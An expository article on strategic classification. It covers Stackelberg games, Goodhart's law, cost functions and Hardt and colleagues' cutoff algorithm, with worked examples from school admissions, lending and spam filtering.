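# Strategic classification with fully rational agents: the Stackelberg game and the social cost of gaming

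## What strategic classification is and where it came from

Strategic classification is the study of how to use a fixed rule to accept or reject people who know the rule and can spend money or effort to change the information it uses. It draws on machine learning for methods of learning such rules from past cases, and on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The usual settings are university admission, lending and hiring. The subject takes its name and standard form from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with an example about books.

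Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school that wants promising pupils could select them by the number of books at home. Parents who find this out can buy cheap books that nobody will read.

The pattern behind the example is strong. In *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010) used surveys of over 70,000 people in 27 nations and found that children from homes with many books got three more years of schooling than children from bookless homes, whatever their parents' education, occupation and class. They saw a home library mostly as a sign that a family reads, talks about what it reads and so builds skills that schools reward. In Australia, where they could check, only 2% of parents with 100 or more books never read. They also saw the low price of books as an advantage of the measure, because a family's library then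 reflects its tastes more than its income. But once a school place depends on the number of books, the same low price lets families buy books without reading them.

### Why an accurate rule stops being accurate

A classifier is a rule that takes some facts about a case, called features, and returns one of a few answers, here "accept" or "reject". A feature might be a test score or the number of books at home. The true label is what the decision-maker (the school, bank or employer) wants to know, such as whether a child will do well. Nobody can observe the true label on the day of the decision, so the decision-maker uses features instead. To build a classifier, the decision-maker collects past cases whose true labels are now known and looks for the rule that would have made the fewest mistakes on them. This is sensible as long as features and labels are related in new cases as they were in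 the old ones.

Some invented numbers show how that can fail. Suppose 1,000 children apply to a school. Of the 400 whose homes have at least 100 books, 300 would do well. Of the 600 whose homes have fewer, 180 would do well. A rule that accepts everyone with at least 100 books gets 720 cases right: 300 acceptances and 420 rejections. Now the school publishes the rule, and every family below the line buys enough books to cross it. The school accepts all 1,000 applicants and is right about 480 of them, fewer than the 520 it would get right by rejecting everyone. The same 480 children would do well as before, but the number of books no longer helps identify them, because the rule led the other families to buy more.

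Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. As Hardt and colleagues word it, once a measure "becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." Goodhart's own version was about policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces the popular wording, in which a measure becomes a "target", to a 1997 remark by Strathern about examinations.

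None of these versions quantifies the effect. Taken literally, the law would make every published classifier useless, and Hardt and colleagues set out to find when that is true. They start from the cost of changing a feature. Suppose no family in the example would buy more than 100 books to get a place. The school can then require 200. Families who start with 100 or more will buy the rest if they need to, families who start with fewer will not find it worthwhile, and the school is back to 720 correct decisions. A decision-maker who knows what changes cost can predict who will make them and set the rule accordingly.

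### Committing before the others move

The 200-book rule works only if the school sticks to it. After families have bought their books, the school could admit everyone with at least 100 and make the same decisions, since the families it rejects all own fewer than that. But if families expected this leniency, they would buy up to 100, and the rule would be worthless again. So the school has to commit to the rule before families act, and they have to believe the commitment.

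Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published his analysis in 1934. One side, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) describes the standard case of two firms that compete on quantity, where a firm that can fix its output first may earn much more than it would if both chose at once. He shows the effect in a small game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

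| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player plays Up, because it gives her more than Down whichever column the other player picks (1 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 2). The column player can predict this, so he plays Left, which gives him 1, instead of Right, which would give him 0. Both end up with 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

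The row player does better if she commits first. If she commits to Up, the column player still plays Left and she still gets 1. If she commits to Down, his best reply is Right and she gets 2. She therefore commits to Down and he plays Right, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium. In general, the leader works out the follower's best reply to each of her choices, then commits to the choice that gives her the highest payoff given that reply.

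Down followed by Right is not a Nash equilibrium, because once he has settled on Right she would rather be playing Up and collecting 3. For the same reason it does her no good merely to announce Down. Conitzer points out that the column player would expect her to go back on it, and would play Left. Her gain comes entirely from having given up the option to change her mind. (She can do better still if she can commit to a lottery. With a 51% chance of Down, Right remains his better reply and she averages 2.49. Hardt and colleagues have the decision-maker publish one definite rule, so the simpler kind of commitment is enough here.)

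Commitment never leaves the leader worse off if she can commit to lotteries over her actions and an indifferent follower chooses the action she prefers. Columbia University's *lecture note 16 stackelberg games* has a short proof. The leader can always commit to what she would have played in her favourite Nash equilibrium, and the follower then either replies as he would have there or picks something she likes at least as much. The theorem doesn't cover how the follower fares. In Conitzer's table the column player gets 1 either way, but in the school example commitment to the higher cutoff makes some families buy a lot of books.

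In strategic classification, the decision-maker first chooses a rule, and the people it judges, the agents, then respond. The standard model also assumes that every agent knows the rule exactly and responds in the way that benefits it most. In practice, a school or lender could keep its rule secret, and Hardt and colleagues note that fear of gaming is a common reason for doing so, notably in credit scoring. But they consider secrecy unreliable because rules leak, outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted, and regulation requires disclosure in some areas. A rule that stays accurate when agents know it would not depend on secrecy.

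### From spam filters to applicants

The idea of treating classification as a game came from computer security. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied spam filters, which had worked well until spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words. Dalvi and colleagues argued that methods for data that drift over time did not help, because they ignore the possibility that the drift depends on the classifier. So they modelled the filter and the spammer as players with their own payoffs, and gave the spammer a cost for every change to a message.

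They tried this on a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter built to anticipate that spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, though it was facing exactly the opponent its designers had assumed. Over many rounds of the word-adding game, the two sides never reached a stable outcome. Padding words came to look suspicious, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the filter's results kept alternating between two levels.

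Hardt and colleagues classify this early work as zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but the label fits Dalvi and colleagues' game poorly. In their experiments, a spam message that got through gave the spammer 20 units of utility and took 1 from the filter, while blocking a legitimate message took at least 10 from the filter and none from the spammer. "Zero-sum" better describes a group of worst-case models reviewed in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), in which the adversary tries to hurt the learner as much as possible. The filter in the 2004 game also never commits to a strategy. It initially doesn't account for the spammer, the spammer exploits it, and it then adapts.

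Brückner and Scheffer thought the worst-case assumption was too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants money and cares about the mail provider's error rate only as a means to it. Their *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) dropped the assumption that the two sides' interests are directly opposed. It had both sides move at once and gave conditions under which the game has a single Nash equilibrium. Their 2011 paper explains that playing a Nash equilibrium is safe for the learner only if the game has only one, the adversary plays it too, and the adversary knows nothing about the filter. The last condition fails if a spammer can send test messages. They therefore made the learner a Stackelberg leader, who commits to a filter that the sender can then inspect.

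They trained each method on small samples of old email and tested it on later messages from four real collections. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a standard classifier (a support vector machine) in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against the filter from their own Nash model, in which both sides move simultaneously, it won 16 comparisons and lost 14. These results support anticipating a response from spammers, but they are much weaker evidence for modeling the filter as committing first.

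Hardt and colleagues applied the game, previously used for spam filtering, to people. Their preprint is dated November 2015, and the paper appeared in January 2016 at a theoretical computer science conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Like Brückner and Scheffer, they rejected zero-sum payoffs, because in most uses both sides can benefit, as when a good college admits a good student. Dalvi and colleagues had let only the spam change, and Brückner and Scheffer had merged all senders, honest and abusive, into a single player. In Hardt and colleagues' game, a whole population of agents responds, both qualified and unqualified. All of them want acceptance and weigh it against the cost of changing their features.

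The other change is more technical. Brückner and Scheffer computed their equilibrium on the training sample, looking for the filter that does best on a few hundred known messages after the sender has rewritten them. Hardt and colleagues defined the equilibrium on the population from which the sample comes. This suits a school, for example, which has already dealt with last year's applicants and needs a rule for the next ones. Besides finding the best rule for the sample, one must then prove that a rule which does nearly as well as possible on the sample will also do so on people outside it, and say how many examples that takes.

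In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) credits Hardt and colleagues with introducing the problem. The field now has several names, including "incentive-aware machine learning" and "performative prediction", though the latter properly covers any case in which deploying a predictive model changes the data it is applied to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating that wider subject as Goodhart's law under a new name.

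### Three questions

The decision-maker wants to find the best rule. In the school example, it was easy to see that a cutoff of 200 books restores the lost accuracy. With many features, and costs that differ by feature, finding the best rule can be easy or practically impossible, depending on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues mainly studied this problem, and so did most later work for some years.

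Under the 200-book rule, a child who would do well but whose family owns 120 books gets in only if the family buys another 80. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) objected in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that earlier work had considered only the institution's side, not the burden on the people being judged. In their credit example, creditworthy Americans open extra credit lines on a schedule to raise their scores, and a lender that raises the score it requires to allow for such tactics raises it for them too.

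Some of this effort improves nobody, such as acquiring books that go unread, but people also respond to rules in ways that do them good. Podimata contrasts an applicant who games the rule by switching schools for a better class rank with one who becomes a better candidate by studying harder. Even effort that brings no improvement might help identify qualified people if it is easier for them than for others, which is the idea behind the economist Michael Spence's model of education as a signal.

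## Setting up the game and the cost of gaming

Hardt and colleagues call the decision-maker "Jury" and the person being judged "Contestant". They first define the game for a Jury that already knows everything relevant about the population. No real school or bank knows this much, but this version sets an upper limit on how well any of them could do.

### The game with full information

The game has four ingredients:

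- a population X, meaning every set of features a person could have or could move to
- a distribution D, which gives how common each x in X is before anyone changes anything
- a cost function c, where c(x, x') is what it costs to go from features x to features x', and is never negative
- a target classifier h, which gives the true label of each x: +1 for qualified, −1 for unqualified

The decision-maker knows c, D and h, and publishes a classifier f that labels every point of X as +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees f and picks a response Δ, which moves each x to a point Δ(x). The decision-maker's payoff is its accuracy, the probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x)) when x is drawn from D. Contestant's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)) over D.

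In the accuracy formula, h takes the original features and f takes the changed ones, which reflects the assumption that buying books does not make someone a better pupil.

Formally, Contestant is one player who moves the whole population at once. Nobody's payoff depends on what anyone else does, so the average payoff is highest when each person does what is best for them, and we can equally treat Contestant as many separate agents. The distinction would matter if the school had a fixed number of places, because applicants would then compete with each other, but the classifier in this game can accept everyone.

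The strategic maximum, as Hardt and colleagues call it, is the highest accuracy the decision-maker can get from any classifier when agents respond in their own best interest. It can be low even for a decision-maker who knows every true label, but sometimes a stricter threshold gives perfect accuracy despite gaming. Suppose a school admits applicants by a test with possible scores of 0, 1 and 2. Half the applicants score 0 and are unqualified, half score 1 and are qualified, and nobody scores 2 without gaming. Each extra point costs an applicant 1.5, and admission is worth 2. If the school accepts scores of 1 and above, everyone who scored 0 raises their score to 1 and gets in, so the school is right about half the applicants. If it accepts only a score of 2, the qualified applicants raise their scores at a cost of 1.5, but the unqualified ones don't, because it would cost them 3. The school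 is then right about everyone, so the strategic maximum is 1.

Without a score of 2 on the test, any rule that accepts a score of 1 lets everybody in. Rejecting everybody is no better, so the strategic maximum drops to a half. The school knows exactly as much as before, but it no longer has a score that only qualified applicants find worth reaching.

With three possible scores, one can find the best classifier by checking all eight ways to label them. The number of labelings doubles with each added score, so 20 scores have over a million. Whether there is a faster method depends on the cost function, which is why the choice of cost function matters so much in strategic classification.

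### The game with only labelled examples

In the second version, the "statistical classification game", the decision-maker knows the cost function c but not D or h. It can request labelled examples drawn from the population, each consisting of features and a true label, and must then publish a classifier f. Contestant now knows only c and f, but nothing else affects what an agent should do. The payoffs are the same. Hardt and colleagues count a learning method as successful if, with high probability, its accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the strategic maximum.

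The training examples show people's features before any gaming. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*: agents alter their features only when the finished classifier judges them, never in the training data. This is a demanding assumption because past data may already reflect gaming. A bank's old records, for example, describe borrowers who had adapted to whatever rule the bank used at the time. The assumption is more plausible when a feature is new to the decision, such as the number of books at home for a school that had never asked about it.

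Hardt and colleagues also treat the true label as a definite function of the features, so two children with identical records are either both qualified or both not. Milli and colleagues instead give each x an outcome likelihood, the probability that a person with those original features is qualified. Some mistakes are then unavoidable even if nobody games, because people with the same features can differ in whether they are qualified.

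### What "fully rational" assumes

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) call the usual account of agents "standard microfoundations". Economists use "microfoundations" to mean the assumptions about individuals that support a theory of aggregate behavior. The standard account combines several assumptions, and a decision-maker should check each one before relying on the results.

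Every agent knows the rule exactly, including, for example, how much test scores count and where the cutoff is. Podimata traces this assumption to the older literature on Stackelberg games. She thinks it is useful for working out what is possible in the worst case, but far from how people actually deal with algorithms.

Every agent also finds the best change and makes it. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) write that an agent changes features if and only if the expected benefit outweighs the cost. No agent overshoots to be safe or gives up too early. Milli and colleagues made this assumption but said that people are unlikely to behave this way in practice, and later user studies gave some support to that doubt.

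The decision-maker knows the cost of gaming and the value of acceptance, and only each agent's starting point is hidden from it. In the simplest version, costs are the same for everyone and do not change. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* that one decision rule may change the cost of gaming the next. For example, when American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

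The game assumes that everyone wants to be accepted, and equally so. This is natural for university places and loans, so it is easy to overlook. Sundaram and colleagues give a case where it fails. Early in the pandemic, people who could work from home or had paid leave tended to want a COVID-19 test, while some people on lower incomes without paid leave preferred not to have one, for fear of losing pay. If a rule decided who got tested, some people would game it to get a test and others to avoid one.

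Finally, nothing an agent does changes the true label. Alhanouti and colleagues apply this to both a student who hires a tutor to learn test tricks and a student who cheats. Each gets a higher score without becoming more likely to graduate. Effort that makes people better qualified requires a different model.

### The best response

From these assumptions, we can work out what each agent will do. We use Hardt and colleagues' labels of −1 and +1 and assume that an agent incurs no cost if it leaves its features unchanged.

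An agent the rule already accepts gets 1 by staying, which is the most anyone can get, so it stays. A rejected agent who stays gets −1. Moving to another rejected point gives −1 minus the cost of the move, which is never better. Moving to an accepted point x' gives 1 − c(x, x'), so if the agent moves at all, it should move to the accepted point with the lowest cost. This is better than staying if 1 − c(x, x') > −1, or c(x, x') < 2.

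So the rule accepts an agent exactly when it accepts some point the agent can reach at a cost of less than 2. This simplifies the decision-maker's problem, because predicting a rule's accuracy requires knowing which agents can get accepted but not where they move.

The 2 arises only because the outcomes are labelled −1 and +1, which are 2 apart. Milli and colleagues label them 0 and 1, as most later papers do, so their agents will accept a cost of up to 1. Only the ratio of cost to gain affects behaviour, so halving or doubling every cost converts between the scales. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that the same rescaling can account for differences between people. Someone who wants a place twice as much behaves like someone for whom every change costs half as much, and so does someone rich enough to feel each expense half as much.

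Agents may be willing to pay more than they can afford, so *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) gives each agent a budget as well as a gain. Only the smaller of the two matters for predicting who moves. An applicant who values a place at $50,000 but has $500 to spend will act like one who values it at $500, even though the place matters far more to them.

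Papers differ on what an agent does when the cost exactly equals the gain. Hardt and colleagues have this agent stay, while Milli and colleagues' agents move if the cost is "at most" the gain. Hu and colleagues' text says agents move when the cost is less than 1, but their formal result has them move at exactly 1 too. The convention makes no difference in a large population with smoothly varying features, because hardly anyone is exactly indifferent, but it can change the best rule in a small discrete example. In the earlier test with scores of 0, 1 and 2, if each point costs exactly 2 and indifferent agents stay, nobody games, and the school should accept scores of 1 and above. If indifferent agents move, that rule accepts everyone, and the school should accept only a score of 2.

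An agent may also have several changes that would get it accepted at the same lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues let the agent pick any of them, which does no harm because the rule accepts the agent in every case. In Brückner and Scheffer's spam game, the filter's loss could depend on exactly how the sender changed a message, so they chose the filter to minimize its loss under the worst of the sender's best responses. They then chose a cost that left the sender only one best response in the cases they solved.

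### What the cost stands for

In the example of the books, the cost is money. Hu and colleagues count anything that makes a change hard, including time and effort, and use test preparation as their example. In the model, every cost must be in the same units as the gain. On Milli and colleagues' scale, a cost of 0.4 means that the change uses up 40% of what acceptance is worth to the agent.

A spammer's cost of gaming can be lost revenue. Deleting a link from a message takes no effort, but the message may then earn nothing. Hardt and colleagues tried to capture this loss when they modelled spam reviews on Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. They scaled each of 15 features so that its typical spread was one unit. Removing links, phone numbers or email addresses cost 1 per unit, as did gaining followers, while adding words cost 0.1. They did not claim that these costs were realistic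 and called the exact values "rather arbitrary".

(Their general formula for this case has a slip in it. If g(x) is how useful message x is to the spammer, going from x to x' loses g(x) − g(x'). They print the difference the other way round, which would charge the spammer for making a message more useful. The costs in the experiment have the right sign.)

### Choosing a cost function

Hardt and colleagues' main results are for what they call separable costs:

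c(x, x') = max(0, c2(x') − c1(x))

This cost is the value of c2 at the end point minus the value of c1 at the starting point, or zero if that difference is negative. For example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays the price of 100 books minus the value of the 50 it already has. The definition also requires every value of c1 to be a value of c2, so that each agent has some free option. When c1 and c2 are the same function, as with the books, staying put is free.

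With a separable cost, all agents agree on which accepted point costs least to reach. The credit for the starting point differs between agents but doesn't depend on where an agent moves, so everyone who moves can move to the accepted point with the lowest c2. This makes the best classifier easy to find. A separable cost is wrong when agents would disagree about which point costs least. For example, if one applicant could easily improve an essay and another could easily improve a test score, no pair of functions c1 and c2 would describe them both.

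The simplest separable cost is linear. Each feature i has a price αi per unit, and the total is cut off at zero:

c(x, x') = max(0, α1(x'1 − x1) + … + αn(x'n − xn))

The cost function needs only one number per feature, which someone might be able to estimate. Milli and colleagues use the one-feature version for American credit scores, where α is the cost of raising the score by one point, and they call this model coarse. Assigning zero cost to decreases is reasonable when the decision-maker prefers high values, since a credit record is usually easier to ruin than to build.

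With several features, though, the formula also lets agents offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another, because the cutoff at zero applies to the total. Hardt and colleagues describe it as letting agents raise each feature at a linear cost and lower it for free. If two features have the same cost per point, an agent can raise one by a point and lower the other by a point at no cost. Hu and colleagues object to a similar property of Milli and colleagues' model, since a student can't get a higher SAT score for free by accepting a worse record of extracurricular activities. In their own model, agents can only raise features.

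The main alternative to a separable cost is a distance, which depends on the change itself. Brückner and Scheffer used the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared changes in the features. The cost is then very low for small changes and very high for large ones, which seems right for something like rewording a message. Squared distance is also convenient for calculus, and it gave Brückner and Scheffer a unique best reply. It is harder to defend for admissions or lending, because it makes lowering a score as costly as raising it.

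*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) lists two conditions that a cost should satisfy: making no change should cost nothing, and going somewhere directly should never cost more than going via a stop on the way. Squared distance fails the second condition. A move of one unit costs 1, but two moves of half a unit cost 0.5 in total, and ten moves of a tenth cost 0.1. An agent who could take small enough steps would face almost no cost. The game allows only one move, so this doesn't affect the mathematics, but squared distance could not be used to set actual prices.

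Unsquared distances don't have this problem. Lv and colleagues report that the usual choice is now the Mahalanobis distance, a straight-line distance that weights the features and allows for links between them. Alhanouti and colleagues use a general form of this, in which a matrix's diagonal entries set the cost of changing each feature and its other entries let a change in one feature affect the cost of changing another. But such a cost depends only on the size and direction of the change, so going from 50 to 55 on a test costs the same as going from 95 to 100, even though the second gain is probably harder. A separable cost can make the cost of the last five points arbitrarily high.

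One could also assume only that the cost is a metric, meaning that it is positive for every real change, the same in both directions, and never lower for a detour than for the direct route. This covers cases where the cost depends on the particular pair of points, such as a move from one school district to another. Podimata describes a related approach that represents the possible changes as a network, where each link has its own cost and an agent incurs the cost of every link along the way. However, Hardt and colleagues prove that for general metrics, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. A metric also brings back the requirement that getting worse costs as much as getting better.

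That requirement is a good reason to start from a separable cost in the usual settings of admission, hiring and lending. The drawback of a separable cost is that agents can trade one feature for another at no cost, and how much this matters depends on the rule the decision-maker publishes.

### Which feature an agent changes

Suppose a university marks applicants on a test and an essay, each from 0 to 10. It multiplies the test mark by three and the essay mark by two, and accepts applicants whose total is at least 30. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant. Raising the test mark by one point costs 0.30, and raising the essay mark by one point costs 0.10. As in Hu and colleagues' model, applicants cannot lower their marks.

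An applicant with 6 on the test and 3 on the essay has a total of 18 + 6 = 24, and needs 6 more. She could get them in several ways:

| Change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test up by 2 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Test up by 1, essay up by 1.5 | 3 + 3 | 0.45 |
| Essay up by 3 | 6 | 0.30 |

Spending only on the essay is cheapest, even though the test counts for more, because the essay has a higher ratio of weight to cost. Spending 1 on the essay buys 2/0.10 = 20 points, compared with 3/0.30 = 10 for the test.

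Hu and colleagues prove this for any number of features. Let the rule give feature i a weight of gi, let a unit of it cost ci, and let the agent spend ti on it. The agent gains ti × gi/ci points from that feature. The total gain can't exceed the total spending multiplied by the highest ratio gi/ci, and it reaches that limit only if all the spending goes to features that have this ratio. So an agent who moves at all raises only the feature with the best ratio, and just far enough to reach the cutoff. (If several features tie, any mix of them will do. If the best feature reaches its maximum, the agent has to go on to the next best.)

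This makes behaviour very sensitive to the weights. If the university lowers the essay's weight from 2 to anything above 1, applicants who game still work only on their essays. If the weight falls just below 1, they all switch to the test. They work on only one mark because the cost is linear. If raising the test and essay marks instead cost 0.30 and 0.10 times the square of the number of marks gained, the same applicant would raise her test mark by about 0.86 and her essay mark by about 1.71.

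The result also depends on the ban on lowering marks. Under Hardt and colleagues' truncated linear cost, the applicant could let her test mark fall from 6 to 4 and raise her essay mark from 3 to 9. The 0.60 credit for the lower test mark would cancel the cost of the higher essay mark, and her total of 12 + 18 = 30 would get her in at no cost. Only weights in proportion to the costs, here 3 to 1, rule out all such trades, and the algorithm for separable costs uses rules that prevent them.

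### A running example

With a single feature, there are no trade-offs between features, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out the game. Suppose applicants' scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant with score x is qualified with probability x. Acceptance is worth 1. Raising a score costs 5 per unit and lowering it is free, so c(x, x') = 5 × max(0, x' − x). An applicant who is indifferent between raising their score and keeping it raises it.

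If nobody changed their score, the most accurate cutoff would be 0.5, because applicants above it are more likely than not to be qualified and applicants below it are not. This is the unadjusted cutoff. But applicants are willing to spend up to 1, which buys an increase of 1/5 = 0.2. If the school publishes a cutoff of 0.5, this is what happens:

| Original score | Cost of reaching 0.5 | Response | Gain minus cost |
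|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.50 | stays, rejected | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | moves to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | moves to 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | moves to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0 | stays, accepted | 1 |

The cutoff of 0.5 admits everyone who started at 0.3 or above, or 70% of applicants instead of 50%. The fifth of applicants who started between 0.3 and 0.5 now all show a score of exactly 0.5, leaving that range empty. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for a wide class of costs, fully rational agents always leave such a break in the scores if the rule leads anyone to move. A score of 0.5 used to mean an even chance of being qualified, but these applicants' original scores average 0.4, so only 40% of them are qualified.

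*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) has the same pattern for any cost that rises steadily with the increase in score: agents in a band below the cutoff move exactly to it, and everyone else stays where they are. It assumes that agents cannot lower their scores, rather than that they can do so for free, but this doesn't change the result because no agent wants a lower score. In the running example, the band is 0.2 wide for any cutoff t from 0.2 to 1, so the cutoff admits everyone whose original score is at least t − 0.2.

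## Finding the best classifier when costs are separable

In the running example, a published cutoff of 0.5 lets in everyone who started at 0.3 or above, and the natural remedy is a higher cutoff. Hardt and colleagues prove that with a separable cost, some cutoff on c2 is at least as accurate under gaming as any other rule, including rules that accept only certain bands of scores. Here c2 is the part of the cost that depends on the end point.

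### Why a cutoff is enough

For the proof, suppose the decision-maker publishes a rule f, however complicated, and acceptance is worth 2, as it is on Hardt and colleagues' scale.

1. Among all the points that f accepts, find the lowest price c2 and call it s.
2. An agent's credit c1(x) is the same wherever it goes, so its cheapest way in is a point priced s. Getting there costs s − c1(x), or nothing if that is negative.
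3. The agent goes there if the cost is less than 2. So f ends up admitting exactly the agents with c1(x) > s − 2.
4. Now replace f with a rule f' that accepts every point priced s or more. The lowest accepted price is still s, so by step 3 the new rule admits the same agents.

The classifiers f and f' accept the same people, so they are equally accurate for any population and any true labels.

In the book example, suppose the school accepts families with exactly 200 books or any prime number of books above 350. Giving books away is free, so the families that can get in are those that start with 100 or more, the same families that could get in if the school required at least 200.

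With linear costs, this can be drawn on a graph with the test mark on one axis and the essay mark on the other. The prices are again 0.30 and 0.10 per point, and applicants can lower their marks for free. All points with the same total price lie on a straight line, and an applicant can move along it at no cost by trading test marks for essay marks. Only moving to a more expensive line costs anything. Whatever shape the accepted region has, applicants aim for the point where it touches the cheapest line. The university can therefore accept everything on or above that line without changing who gets in.

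The university's earlier rule required three times the test mark plus twice the essay mark to reach 30. The cheapest point that meets it is 3⅓ on the test and 10 on the essay, priced at 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00. An applicant with 3 on the test and 2 on the essay scores only 13, but her marks are already worth 1.10, so she can get in for another 0.90. The rule admits the same people as one requiring three times the test mark plus the essay mark to reach 20.

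The weights in that second rule are 3 to 1 because the costs of raising the two marks are 3 to 1. With a linear cost, the weights depend only on the cost function, so a mark that predicts success well but is easy to raise gets a low weight. The university can still use past cases to choose the cutoff.

Milli and colleagues prove a similar result under an extra assumption, that moving to features with a higher outcome likelihood always costs something and moving to features with a lower one is free. The agents who can reach a cutoff most easily are then the most likely to be qualified. Under this assumption, the most accurate cutoff on outcome likelihood is at least 0.5, which is the best cutoff without gaming. Accuracy never falls as the cutoff rises towards its best value, and never increases as the cutoff rises past it. Hardt and colleagues' proof doesn't need the assumption, but without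 it the agents with the most credit may be the wrong ones to admit.

### Accuracy in the running example

The running example satisfies Milli and colleagues' assumption, so only the height of the cutoff is left to choose. Call the lowest original score that gets in the effective cutoff, a. Applicants below a are rejected, which is correct with probability 1 − x, and applicants above it are accepted, which is correct with probability x. Adding these up over all scores gives

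accuracy = (a − a²/2) + (1/2 − a²/2) = 1/2 + a − a²

This is highest at a = 0.5, where it is 0.75. Nobody can do better from these scores even without gaming, because an applicant who scores 0.6 is still unqualified 40% of the time. Since applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2, the effective cutoff is 0.2 below the published one:

| Published cutoff | Effective cutoff | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
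| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

Ignoring gaming lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. The loss is small, even though a fifth of all applicants game the rule, because 40% of those applicants are qualified. Admitting them is a mistake 60% of the time, and rejecting them would be a mistake 40% of the time. Publishing a cutoff of 0.7, the Stackelberg cutoff, recovers the whole loss, but qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 then have to game the rule to get in.

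The decision-maker can also overcorrect. If it publishes a cutoff of 0.7 and nobody games, the effective cutoff is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.71, the same as when it publishes 0.5 and agents do game.

### Learning the cutoff from examples

A real decision-maker has only past cases with known labels. Hardt and colleagues' Algorithm 1 finds a cutoff from m such cases and the cost function:

1. For each example, work out its credit, t = c1(x).
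2. Find the highest price an agent with that credit could reach for a cost of up to 2. This is the largest value of c2 between t and t + 2 that some point in the population has. Take it as a candidate cutoff, s. (If there is no such value, the candidate is infinity.)
3. Add infinity as a further candidate, which stands for rejecting everyone.
4. For each candidate s, count the mistakes on the examples if everyone with a credit of at least s − 2 gets in and nobody else does.
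5. Publish the candidate with the fewest mistakes, as the rule "accept if c2(x') is at least s".

Trying only these candidates is enough, because the number of mistakes changes only when the effective cutoff passes an example. With m examples, there are m + 1 candidates, each checked against every example. For 7,000 examples, that is about 49 million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds.

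Suppose six people have scores from 1 to 6, and their labels, in order of score, are −, +, −, −, +, +, where + means qualified. Raising a score costs 1 per point and lowering it is free, so the price and the credit both equal the score. Acceptance is worth 2.

| Example | Candidate cutoff s | Scores let in | Misjudged scores | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (−) | 3 | 1 and above | 1, 3, 4 | 3 |
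| 2 (+) | 4 | 2 and above | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 (−) | 5 | 3 and above | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 4 (−) | 6 | 4 and above | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 5 (+) | 7 | 5 and above | 2 | 1 |
| 6 (+) | 8 | 6 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| (none) | infinity | nobody | 2, 5, 6 | 3 |

The best effective cutoff is 5, so the algorithm publishes a cutoff of 7. This requires the test to allow scores above 6, even though nobody in the sample has one. The remaining mistake is rejecting the qualified person with a score of 2. No rule of any kind could accept this person and reject the two unqualified people with scores of 3 and 4, because those two can reach any accepted score at no greater cost.

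A published cutoff of exactly 7 lets in only the person with a score of 6 and makes two mistakes, because moving from 5 to 7 costs exactly 2 and an indifferent agent in Hardt and colleagues' game stays put. Step 4 counts a credit of exactly s − 2 as enough, while the game requires more than that. The proof avoids this conflict by assuming that no move costs exactly 2. In practice the school would publish a cutoff just under 7, such as 6.9, so that the person with 5 could move at a cost of 1.9 and get in. Any cutoff from 6 up to just under 7 would do equally well on these six people. The best choice within that range depends on people with original scores between 4 and 5, and the sample has none.

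### How many examples it takes

A cutoff that works on the sample might do badly on everyone else. Hardt and colleagues' Theorem 2.3 gives a condition under which it won't. Let ε be the loss of accuracy that the decision-maker can tolerate, δ the acceptable chance of drawing a misleading sample, and H a set of possible true labellings. If

R(H) + 2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the published rule has an accuracy within ε of the strategic maximum, whichever labelling in H is the true one.

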